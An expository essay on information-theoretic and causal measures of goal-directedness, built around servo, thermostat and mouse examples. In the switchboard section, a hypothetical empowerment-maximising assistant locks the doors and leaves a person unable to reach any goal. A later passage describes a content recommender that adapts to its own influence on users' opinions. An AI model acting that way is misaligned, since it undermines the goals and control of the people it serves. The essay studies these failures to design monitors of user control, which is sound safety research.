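Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, goes further and treats the two as equivalent. A self-driving car can start anywhere in a city and end at the same car park. Many starting states lead to few final ones, so the final state no longer reveals where the car began. A single trip can't show this, because the starting point and the traffic have to vary. If a system reduces its entropy, Samengo argues, an observer can always attribute a goal to it, namely the set of states it ends in.

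In fundamental physics, information about the starting conditions can't disappear, so it must have moved somewhere that the observer isn't tracking. Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that lets gas molecules through a door between two chambers in one direction only. The gas gathers in one chamber as if it were trying to shrink. The demon's memory records where each molecule came from. If the observer includes that memory in the system, the entropy stays constant and the gas no longer appears to have a purpose.

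The servo's state alone carries no information about the disturbance, but the state and the action together determine it completely, because S = A⊕D. Similarly, you can't tell how cold the winter was from a thermometer inside a well-heated house, but you can get a good idea from the heating bill.

Samengo concludes that whether a system has a goal depends on where an observer draws its borders. Entropy reduction does seem to depend on those borders, which makes it a poor definition of steering. Cups of coffee and glasses of iced water all end up at room temperature whatever temperature they started at, but few people would say that the drinks had that temperature as a goal. Samengo answers that observers attribute purposes only when the source of a system's order is hidden or too complicated to track, which makes purpose partly a matter of convenience. The definition also infers the goal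 from the final states, so it can't establish whether a system pursues a goal specified beforehand.

The avoider, which is the servo aimed at the opposite of G, shows why that matters. With a fair-coin disturbance, its goal signal still shares 0.531 bits with the state. Given the goal, the disturbance shares no information with the state and 0.531 bits with the action. With a fixed goal, the avoider removes as much entropy as the servo and uses as much information to do so. Every figure matches the servo's because swapping the names of the two goals turns one system into the other. A thermostat built this way would hold a room at 15°C when set to 20°C, and at 20°C when set to 15°C. If a window blew open, it would run the heater longer to keep the room at the wrong temperature.

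## Why information about a goal does not show that it is attained

The avoider scores as high as the servo because the measures depend only on how often each goal occurs with each outcome, not on which outcome attains which goal.

### Relabelling the goals

A relabelling, σ, renames the goals so that no two of them get the same name. Write G′ = σ(G) for the relabelled goal signal. The event G′ = σ(g) is the same event as G = g, so

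P(G′ = σ(g), S = s) = P(G = g, S = s).

Mutual information is a sum over all goals and states, and each term depends only on the probabilities of the goal, the state, and the two together. Relabelling the goals from G to G′ reorders the terms without changing their values, so I(G′;S) = I(G;S).

The same argument covers the other measures. Replacing G with σ(G) leaves a conditional mutual information unchanged, because each determines the other. Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information between the next state and a history of the goal signal, and applying σ to every entry keeps distinct histories distinct, so its value stays the same. Directed information is a sum of conditional mutual informations, so it doesn't change either. For interventional information flow, setting G′ to σ(g) is the same intervention as setting G to g, so the change only reorders the terms in Ay and Polani's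 formula.

*Beyond Normal* (2023) proves that the mutual information between continuous signals stays the same under any continuous one-to-one transformation of each signal. *TENDE* (2025) uses this property to test estimators of transfer entropy, by stretching simulated data into awkward shapes without changing its known transfer entropy.

Granger causality, by contrast, depends on the numerical values of the signals, as Tsur and colleagues note. Shuffling a dial's ten temperature settings would usually make a linear forecast of the room's temperature worse, so the measure would fall. But it can't detect a dial whose scale runs backwards, so that the highest setting produces the lowest temperature, because reversing the scale changes the sign of the regression coefficient but not the forecast errors.

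The servo meets its goal in 90% of steps and the avoider in only 10%, yet both score 0.531 bits. The scores are equal because relabelling the outcomes does not change the amount of information.

The more goals a system can be given, the more ways it can miss them without lowering its score. A precise thermostat with ten equally common settings scores 3.32 bits. Ten settings can be matched one-to-one with ten temperatures in 3,628,800 ways, and all of them give this score. Only one of these matchings is right at every setting, and about 37% are wrong at every setting.

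Renaming the goals in a record never changes the information score, but rewiring a device can change it if people want some outcomes more often than others. Suppose a household wants its heating off on 90% of days and has a faulty switch. "On" always works, but "off" works only half the time. The household gets what it wants on 55% of days, and the switch setting carries 0.093 bits of information about whether the heating is on. If someone crosses the wires, "off" always turns the heating on, and "on" turns it off half the time. The household then gets what it wants on only 5% of days, but the information doubles to 0.186 bits.

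### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how information about a goal relates to attaining it. Their setting is a person who acts alongside an AI system that doesn't know what the person wants, and their concern is how much power the person keeps. The person holds one of N possible goals, fixed before a period of T steps begins. The states that follow make up the trajectory, ξ. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the two, for a given starting state:

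Rev = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G|ξ).

Directed information from a person's goal to the trajectory measures how much an observer learns about the goal, on average, by watching the trajectory. If the person has four equally likely goals, it lies between 0 and 2 bits. It is 0 if the person behaves the same way whatever the goal, or if their behaviour does not affect the trajectory.

The trajectory can't influence a goal that was fixed beforehand, so goal revelation is also the directed information from the goal to the trajectory, which is Massey's sum with the same goal at every step. An experimenter who draws a goal at random, gives it to a system and records the states that follow is measuring goal revelation, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' proofs about it apply to such tests.

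A trajectory may fail to reveal a goal for two reasons. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour (aliasing), or different behaviours may lead to trajectories that an observer can't tell apart (ambiguity). If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, the trajectory can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal, however skilfully the agent acts.

### A chain of four quantities

Their main theorem puts goal revelation between quantities that concern success and influence:

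floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to trajectory ≤ empowerment.

The floor comes from a guessing game. Suppose the person attains the goal with an average probability of c, and no trajectory satisfies two goals at once. An observer can guess the goal by checking which one the trajectory satisfies. The guess is right whenever the person succeeds, so its error rate, e, is at most 1 − c. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the doubt that such an observer can still have to

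H(e) + e log₂(N − 1),

where H(e) is the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability e. The first term is the doubt about whether the guess is right, and the second is the doubt about which of the other N − 1 goals is the true one if it is wrong. Subtracting this from log₂ N, with e = 1 − c, gives the floor. If c is no better than the 1/N that blind guessing would achieve, the floor is 0.

With two goals and a success rate of 90%, the minimum information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which is exactly the servo's score. With ten goals and the same success rate, the minimum is 2.54 bits. A system that often meets varied goals must therefore carry information about those goals.

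Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state the floor in terms of a quantity called individual power, which Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived from a list of desirable properties. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with an optional reduction for delay. Individual power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals.

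Someone who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power at any ζ. Four outcomes, each attainable half the time, also give 1 bit if ζ is 1, but 0 bits if ζ is 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham suggest. If P is the power in bits, 2^P/N replaces c in the floor. The two are equal if ζ is 1 and delay carries no penalty. Otherwise 2^P/N can be smaller than c but not larger, which makes the floor more conservative.

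The next link holds because the goal can affect the trajectory only through what the person does. Writing A for the person's actions,

I(A → ξ) = Rev + I(A → ξ | G).

The last term measures how much the actions help predict the trajectory when the goal is already known. It can't be negative, so the actions' directed information is at least as large as goal revelation. Massey's bound for feedback channels follows in the same way, with a message in place of the goal.

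Feedback is also why the argument uses directed information here. The simplest proof would require the goal and the trajectory to share no information once the actions are known, but that condition fails when people react to events. For example, a gambler who can't affect a coin cheers if it lands on the side they hoped for. The hope and the coin share 0 bits, but anyone who hears the cheer and sees the coin can infer the hope.

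The largest quantity in the chain is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's sequence of actions and the resulting future state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole trajectory instead of the final state and let each action depend on what has happened so far. Empowerment is then the most directed information from actions to trajectory that any way of acting could produce, so the directed information from the person's actual behaviour can't exceed it. In a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results that the actions can produce, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains.

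### Why a purposeful actor can score zero

The term I(A → ξ | G) is 0 for anyone who pursues each goal deterministically.

Consider a driver with four equally likely destinations and two equally good routes to each. If the driver tosses a coin to choose the route, the steering carries 3 bits about the journey, 2 for the destination and 1 for the route. If the driver always takes the same route to each destination, the steering carries only 2 bits, though the driver always arrives in both cases. In the second case, an observer who knows the destination can predict every turn, so watching the steering adds no information.

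The proof goes step by step. The goal and the starting state determine the first action, and the goal and the states so far determine each later action. Someone who knows the goal and those states therefore also knows every action up to that point, so being told the actions can't improve their prediction of the next state.

The steering still moves the car. Zero directed information here means only that the goal and past states fully determine the actions. Likewise, if a thermostat follows a fixed rule, a forecaster who knows that rule, the setting and every reading can't predict the room's temperature any better by also knowing the heater's output. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that maximising directed information from actions is the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate. Ranking drivers by the directed information from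 their steering would therefore put the driver who steers by coin toss first.

The chain also depends on recording everything the actor responds to, and the servo shows why. If the disturbance is a fair coin flip that nobody records, the servo's action shares 0 bits with its state, but the goal shares 0.531 bits with it. The middle link then fails. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues rule this out by assuming that everyone can see the full state. If the trajectory includes the disturbance, the chain holds, and for a single step it gives:

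| | Servo | Avoider | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainment | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Floor from attainment | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
| Directed information from action | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The display carries the most information about its goal, even though it meets that goal no more often than a coin toss would, because an observer who can see the disturbance can undo its effect and recover the goal perfectly. The servo carries less because it also makes random errors, which the observer can't undo from a record of the disturbance. Only the floor ranks the servo above the display.

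### A scrambled interface

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that large values higher up the chain guarantee nothing about the values lower down. One of their examples has two goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that looks the same whichever goal the person had. A lift on the middle floor of a three-storey building, with one button for up and one for down, would behave this way if it failed to move on one press in ten. An observer gains 1 bit of information about the passenger's goal when the lift moves and none when it stays put, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

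If the wires behind the buttons are swapped, passengers who want to go up press "up" and either go down or stay where they are. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but attainment falls from 90% to 0, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0. The same thing happens with any number of equally likely goals if pursuing one never attains another and the rewiring leaves no goal with its original outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no function of goal revelation, or of any other statistic that relabelling leaves unchanged, can guarantee any level of attainment.

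The information still has some value, because a passenger who worked out what had happened could press "down" to go up and succeed 90% of the time. The example assumes that people keep acting as they did before the swap. This is realistic for someone who can't see the results or has only one attempt, but much less so for someone who takes the lift every day.

### A board of useless switches

The other example concerns empowerment. A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms, and each possible goal is to enter one of the rooms. There is also a board with seven switches unrelated to any goal. The person has three steps, and an AI assistant decides whether the doors or the switches work.

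If the assistant enables the switches, the person can flip any one of the seven at each step or do nothing. Those 8 options per step give 8³ = 512 distinct trajectories over three steps, so empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. But when a person who wants to enter a room tries the door, it doesn't open. Nothing changes, so goal revelation and every chance of success are 0.

If the assistant enables the doors, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hub throughout. That gives only 13 possible trajectories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

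| The assistant enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would lock the doors. The margin in favour of the switches grows without limit as the board gets larger or the number of steps increases. Even if the person used the switches to signal which room they wanted, the trajectory could reveal at most 2 bits about the goal, because the entropy of four goals is at most 2 bits.

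Heitzig and Potham had already objected that empowerment cannot be clearly interpreted as the ability to attain goals. This matters in practice because researchers have built assistants around empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an algorithm that rewards an assistant for the effect of the human's actions on future states, so the assistant never has to work out what the human wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that their example applies to such methods wherever a person can control more details than they have goals. That seems common, since people usually care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. However, they constructed the switchboard environment to prove a point, and it provides no evidence about how often a trained assistant would make this mistake.

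### How closely the scores agree in random environments

To see how the quantities compare when nobody has designed the environment to separate them, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with randomly generated probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce the desired one. The averages over all 50,000 states were:

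| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.585 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 bits |
| Floor from attainment | 0.274 bits |

The chain held in every state. Goal revelation was far below the 2.32 bits of entropy in the choice of goal, mainly because the outcomes were random. Ambiguity accounted for 1.687 bits of the shortfall and aliasing for only 0.138. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, about twice the empowerment. The chain allows this because it contains a floor calculated from individual power, not individual power itself. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never less than empowerment for a perfectly rational person making a single choice among outcomes, with ζ = 1.

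In 57.8% of environments, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation. The state with the highest floor also had the highest goal revelation in 41.8%. Two random choices from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment.

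But the simulation left out both problems from the examples. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and no interface had its wires crossed. Adding either problem could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulation therefore gives a fair idea of how much ordinary noise separates the scores, but a tester would still have to rule out scrambling another way.

### Permuted keys

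Relabelling had already come up in the design of interfaces for people who can't use ordinary controls. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train an interface, such as one that turns hand gestures into movements of a spacecraft in a video game, without knowing what the user was trying to do. They saw that maximising the information that the user's command gives about the next state, given the current one, would fail for a keyboard. Randomly permuting the keys leaves a one-to-one match between keys and letters, so the information is unchanged, but hardly anyone could type on the result.

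Their remedy is to add the information that flows from the world to the user:

I(state; command) + I(command; next state | state) = I(command; state and next state together).

The added term is large when a user's commands vary widely overall but are predictable in each state. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them, so a scrambled keyboard should lower the score. They don't minimise noise alone, because an interface could then get a perfect score by frustrating users into giving the same command every time.

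Reddy and colleagues tested the score on more than 540,000 time steps of records of people typing by eye gaze, controlling a simulated robot arm and playing a game called Lunar Lander. The score predicted users' success in four of five sets of records, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In one set of Lunar Lander records, the correlation was at first strongly negative. An automatic assistant was preventing crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence on the next moment but increased it over the whole game. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured each command's effect on the end of the game. They acknowledge that choosing the right delay requires knowing how quickly users want their commands to take effect, and in this case they found the problem by comparing the score with recorded success rates.

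In another experiment, 12 people moved a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction the interface had rotated by an unknown angle. The interface adjusted the angle to maximise the score, and in under 30 minutes it let people reach targets much faster than random angles did. It usually settled on either no rotation or 180 degrees, which makes the cursor move opposite to the mouse. One participant reported handling the reversal by imagining the opposite of the usual movement, and found 90 degrees the hardest.

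A rotation only relabels the directions of movement, so a perfectly consistent user would transmit as much information at 90 degrees as at 0. The remedy separated these two rotations because people struggled at 90 degrees. It didn't separate 0 from 180, because people could easily learn either. That did no harm here, since users who reverse their movements still reach the target. But because the remedy detects confusion rather than failure, it would presumably miss a reversed interface whose users never see the results and so have no reason to hesitate.

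### Comparing success with chance

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues respond to the relabelling problem by checking each trajectory against the goal that the person actually pursued. The floor in their chain already does this, but it requires the probability that people would attain goals they may never have held, which no log of their behaviour contains. They therefore derive another bound, the satisfaction floor, from two averages that a log can supply. One is P, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is K, the average number of candidate goals that a trajectory satisfies, intended or not. K/N is then the chance that a trajectory would satisfy a goal picked at random. The bound is

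Rev ≥ P log₂ [P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between success under pursuit and success by chance.

The proof reduces each pair of goal and trajectory to a single bit, which is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the goal. For real pairs, this bit is 1 with probability P. Shuffling the goals makes them independent of the trajectories, and the bit is then 1 with probability K/N. Goal revelation is the divergence between the real pairs and the shuffled ones. Reducing both to one bit can't increase that divergence, so the divergence between the bits is a floor on goal revelation. Unlike the earlier floor, this one allows a trajectory to satisfy several goals.

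Comparing success with chance avoids giving credit for success that would have happened whatever the goal. Suppose a household's possible goals are a room of at least 15°C, at least 18°C and at least 20°C, and the heater is stuck on full, which keeps the room at 20°C or above. The household's goal is always met, so P is 100%. But K/N is also 100%, because the same temperature meets all three goals, and the bound is therefore 0.

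However, the number of bits alone still doesn't show whether people succeed. Applying the formula to the earlier examples gives:

| System | Success | Chance | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 90% | 50% | 0.531 bits |
| Avoider | 10% | 50% | 0.531 bits |
| Lift | 90% | 45% | 0.654 bits |
| Lift with swapped wires | 0% | 45% | 0.862 bits |

The lower bound on the information is higher for the lift with swapped wires than for the working one, because never succeeding is further from chance than usually succeeding. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the sign of P − K/N shows whether pursuit does better or worse than chance. Anyone who monitors a system this way has to count successes to find that sign, and report it along with the number of bits.

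The satisfaction floor is also the same for the servo and the display when the disturbance flips the state in 10% of steps. Both succeed 90% of the time against a chance rate of 50%, so both score 0.531 bits. Telling them apart still requires a disturbance test.

To use the bound on a real system, an analyst needs to label which goal each person was pursuing and whether they attained it. The result also depends on the list of candidate goals and on how the analyst divides the record into periods. The bound as stated assumes that the goals are equally likely, but the proof still works for unequal frequencies if the analyst calculates the chance rate by pairing each trajectory with goals drawn at those frequencies. A goal without an end, such as never entering a certain room, is assessed only up to the end of the period.

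If an assistant makes some goals unattainable and its users stop pursuing them, those failures no longer appear in the log and P can rise. Individual power would fall, because it includes goals that nobody currently pursues, but calculating it requires a model of how people would behave if they pursued those goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the satisfaction floor to monitor how much control users keep over a deployed AI system. They advise against training the system to raise the floor, because rewarding a system on a measurement corrupts the measurement. They do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.

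## Measures that add a standard of success

The servo and the avoider carry equal information about their goals, and the satisfaction floor distinguishes them only if someone also counts successes. Three proposals build a standard of success into the measure itself. The first tests whether information helps a system survive, the second measures how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour, and the third tests whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

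### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call information semantic, or meaningful, if a system needs it to continue existing. They test this by scrambling the information and observing what happens to the system. Rocks swapped between fields would be in much the same condition a year later, but if birds that had hidden food were moved to unfamiliar forests, more of them would die because the hiding places they remembered would be wrong.

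To put a number on survival, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a viability function, which by default is the negative entropy of the system's state at some later time τ. Their reasoning is that living matter can take far fewer arrangements than dead matter, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in one of the few that work. The value of the information is the entropy it prevents:

ΔV = H(X_τ after scrambling) − H(X_τ without scrambling).

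This idea has two forms. The stored form is the information a system has about its environment at the start, measured by the mutual information between them. Scrambling this information means pairing each system with a randomly drawn environment, then letting both run as usual. The observed form is the information a system gains as it runs, measured by transfer entropy from the environment to the system. Scrambling this information leaves the starting conditions the same, but makes the system respond at every step as it would on average, regardless of what its environment is doing. An animal that looks for food in one of two places would then respond as if it saw the food in either place at random, and would find it only half the time.

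Much of the information a system has may not affect its viability, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also try partial scrambling, which blurs some distinctions and keeps others. They define the amount of semantic information as the least information that can remain without any change in viability.

They illustrate the stored form with a simulated agent on a row of five squares. It starts in the middle and knows exactly which square contains food, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can eat from one square away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle squares. Treating those three as one leaves 1.37 bits, all of which matter. Over five time steps, the information is worth 22.1 bits of viability. That figure is large because the model gives a dead agent 100 bits of internal entropy.

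In another version, the agent walks away from the food. It still has 2.32 bits of information, of which 1.37 are meaningful, but their value is now −13.7 bits. Only the value distinguishes this agent from one that seeks food, because both have the same amount of semantic information.

However, the default viability function doesn't distinguish the servo from the avoider. With a fixed goal and a fair-coin disturbance, both remove 0.531 bits of entropy from the state, so scrambling their estimates lowers viability equally for both. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be outside its viable states. Their simulated avoider scores badly only because death has such high entropy in the model.

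Survival is also the wrong standard for many goals. A thermostat stays intact even when the room is cold. The target-seeking torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues considered purposeful destroys itself when it hits its target, so by this standard its information about the target would have negative value. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, likewise object that viability can't capture all possible goals.

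The method of scrambling works with other standards, though. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention using the probability that a system is in a chosen set of states, and attainment is a natural counterpart for a system with a goal signal. Suppose an experimenter either feeds each test system a random goal in place of the real one, or shuffles its estimates of the disturbance between steps. With disturbances in 10% of steps, the attainment rates are:

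| | Nothing scrambled | Goal scrambled | Estimates scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 90% | 50% | 75.6% |
| Display | 90% | 50% | 90% (it has none) |
| Avoider | 10% | 50% | 24.4% |

Scrambling the goal separates the avoider from the other two, because the avoider does better when the goal is scrambled. Scrambling the estimates separates the servo from the display. The servo loses 14.4 points, but this overstates how much its estimates help, because scrambled estimates misinform the servo and make it react to false alarms. A servo that ignored its estimates and assumed there was never a disturbance would still succeed 90% of the time.

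The observed form also inherits a weakness of transfer entropy. If a system's own past already predicts its environment, the transfer entropy is zero, so there is nothing to scramble. This happens with the pair of bits that copy each other perfectly, even though each bit depends entirely on the other.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend survival as a standard, arguing that it applies to any physical system and that nearly every other goal requires it. Replacing survival with attainment of a goal gives up that generality and requires somebody to specify the goal.

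### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues let the analyst specify any goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps them predict what it will do.

The measure needs a prediction of how a system with the goal would behave, and it can't assume that the system is perfect. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that would achieve it. For a single choice, this predicts action a in situation s with probability

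π_β(a|s) = exp(β·E[U|a,s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U|a′,s]), summed over the available actions a′,

where E[U|a,s] is the utility to expect from that action. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β rises, the prediction moves toward the best action. The score is

max over β of the average of [log π_β(A|s) − log(1/n)],

where A is the action the system actually takes and n is the number of actions available. It is the improvement over a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely. For a series of decisions, the improvements add up.

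The simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. If the model assigns probability q to the mouse going to the cheese, the score is 1 + 0.8 log₂ q + 0.2 log₂(1 − q) bits. The score is highest when q is 0.8, which gives 0.278 bits, or 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They also offer a signed version of the score that is negative if the system does worse than random choice.

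The test systems show what the measure rewards. Take the utility to be 1 if the next state matches the goal signal and 0 otherwise, and let each system "see" whatever its action depends on. The scores are:

| | Disturbance in 10% of steps | Fair-coin disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Servo | 0.82 bits | 1 bit |
| Display | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Avoider, unsigned | 0.82 bits | 1 bit |
| Avoider, signed | −0.82 bits | −1 bit |

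At the original rate of disturbance, the display gets the maximum score for "match the setting" because its only action is to copy the setting, and nothing else it could do without sensing the disturbance would work better. It would still get the maximum score if disturbances flipped 49% of its states, though it would then match the setting only 51% of the time. At 50%, its action no longer affects its chance of success, and the score drops to zero.

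When disturbances are rare, the servo scores less than the display because false alarms are as common as correct warnings, each occurring in 9% of steps. After a warning, both actions are equally likely to succeed, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict which one the servo will take. Only the 82% of steps without a warning add to the score, at 1 bit each. When a disturbance has a 50% chance of occurring, the estimate is worth following at every step, but an analyst who didn't know about the estimate would see only random actions and give the servo 0 bits.

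A constant goal is not a problem for this measure. The fixed-goal servo scores as high as the ordinary one because the measure compares its actions with the alternatives it had, not with what it does under other goals. The score therefore depends on which alternatives the analyst includes. A broken screen stuck on "20" would score highly for the goal of showing 20 if the analyst assumed it could have shown something else.

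MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own outputs, so they say measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very insightful. The target has to be something beyond the output, such as the room's temperature for a thermostat. If the system takes instructions, the utility function has to include the instruction too. A utility function defined only on the servo's state would have to rank either 0 or 1 higher. Since the servo aims at each half the time, neither ranking would help predict its actions, and the score would be 0 bits instead of 1.

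### An experiment beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. A wind blows the agent one extra square toward the cliff with probability 0.3. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version. One score used the actual reward. The other used a small neural network to search for whatever utility function best predicted the agent's behaviour. In nats, the results were:

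| Squares in the goal | Actual reward | Best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the goal got wider, with a slight rise at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The satisfaction floor adjusts for this in a similar way, by comparing success with chance. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, as it would if only those squares were rewarded.

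The search can miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound. It seems to have missed the best one when the goal was a single square, because the function it found scored lower than the actual reward.

When 10% of the agent's steps were random, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility found. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly steep for an agent that still does the right thing nine times in ten. A likely reason is that a random step beside a cliff can lose a lot of reward. In the model, an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This agent made both equally often, so the model could match its poor results only with much more random behaviour. A low score can therefore mean that the system makes a different kind of mistake from the one the model predicts.

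The measure also covers only the circumstances in which the system was observed. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that likes turning right get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from such coincidences.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues test whether a system is an agent by asking whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects. In their causal diagrams, each variable has a second variable that represents its mechanism, the rule by which it depends on other variables, and they intervene on both. For example, turning a thermostat's dial changes the value of a variable, while rewiring the heater so that it cools the room changes a mechanism.

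The difference matters because a system can adapt to a change of mechanism only if it can find out about the change. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares on slippery ice. It reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and slides to the other one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. An experimenter who pushes the mouse left in a single trial changes only its position. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and keeps it like that for many trials, a mouse that wants the cheese will learn to head left.

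Further interventions show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the ice. That would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choices no longer affect its position, it should also stop adapting to where the cheese is likely to be. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every intervention, which few real systems do.

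This approach suits goals that have no input signal, such as a rat's preferred body temperature, which an experimenter cannot set directly. If the rat had learned to press a lever for warm air, the experimenter could make the lever deliver cold air instead and see whether the rat stopped pressing. The goal stays the same throughout, so a change in the rat's behaviour would show the goal's influence.

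Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that recommends online content. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed with other colleagues rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, to keep it from manipulating people's opinions. But if that model was trained on past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the model's predictions, and therefore what the system learned to recommend. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, though nobody had given it that goal.

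The test doesn't separate the servo from the display. Suppose someone rewires all three test systems so that each action has the opposite effect. The servo and the display then meet their goals in 10% of steps instead of 90%, and the avoider in 90% instead of 10%. None of them changes its behaviour, so none is an agent by this standard. Counting the designers as part of the system, as Kenton and colleagues suggest for thermostats, doesn't separate the two either. A manufacturer that knew about the reversed wiring would redesign the servo and would also redesign a display that showed the wrong digits, so both would count as agents.

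Most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, are like the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say the training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They say the finished policy usually isn't an agent, because it no longer changes.

MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure grew out of this work, criticise the test for giving only a yes-or-no answer and for being hard to use in practice. They also object that nothing determines which variables count as mechanisms. The mouse in their example has the same causal structure as the mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example, but the algorithm finds an agent only if the diagram labels some variables as mechanisms.

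### Whether a goal is in the eye of the beholder

All three proposals depend on an analyst's choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose a viability function, and MacDermott and colleagues choose a utility function and a set of variables. Kenton and colleagues discover the goal by experiment, but they acknowledge that the result depends on which variables are in the diagram. If an analyst leaves a tenant's comfort out of the diagram, the algorithm will label the room's temperature as the goal. Pandžić and colleagues call the test observer-relative for this reason.

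Such choices are part of the reason Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well the system fits the framework used to model it. They point out that it is hard to say exactly what a mouse wants, and they give examples in which the framework fails. In a maze with no cheese, everything the mouse does is equally good for getting cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse a score of zero whether it searches every corner or goes to sleep.

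Another example has two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Methods exist for calculating the best strategy in such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Measures designed for one agent in an environment without other agents may therefore be of little use for AI systems that interact with people and one another.

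Dennett had already considered the worry that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, without needing to think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. Dennett argues that they would still be missing something "perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that can be described only in terms of beliefs and desires. He calls treating a system as having beliefs and desires taking the intentional stance.

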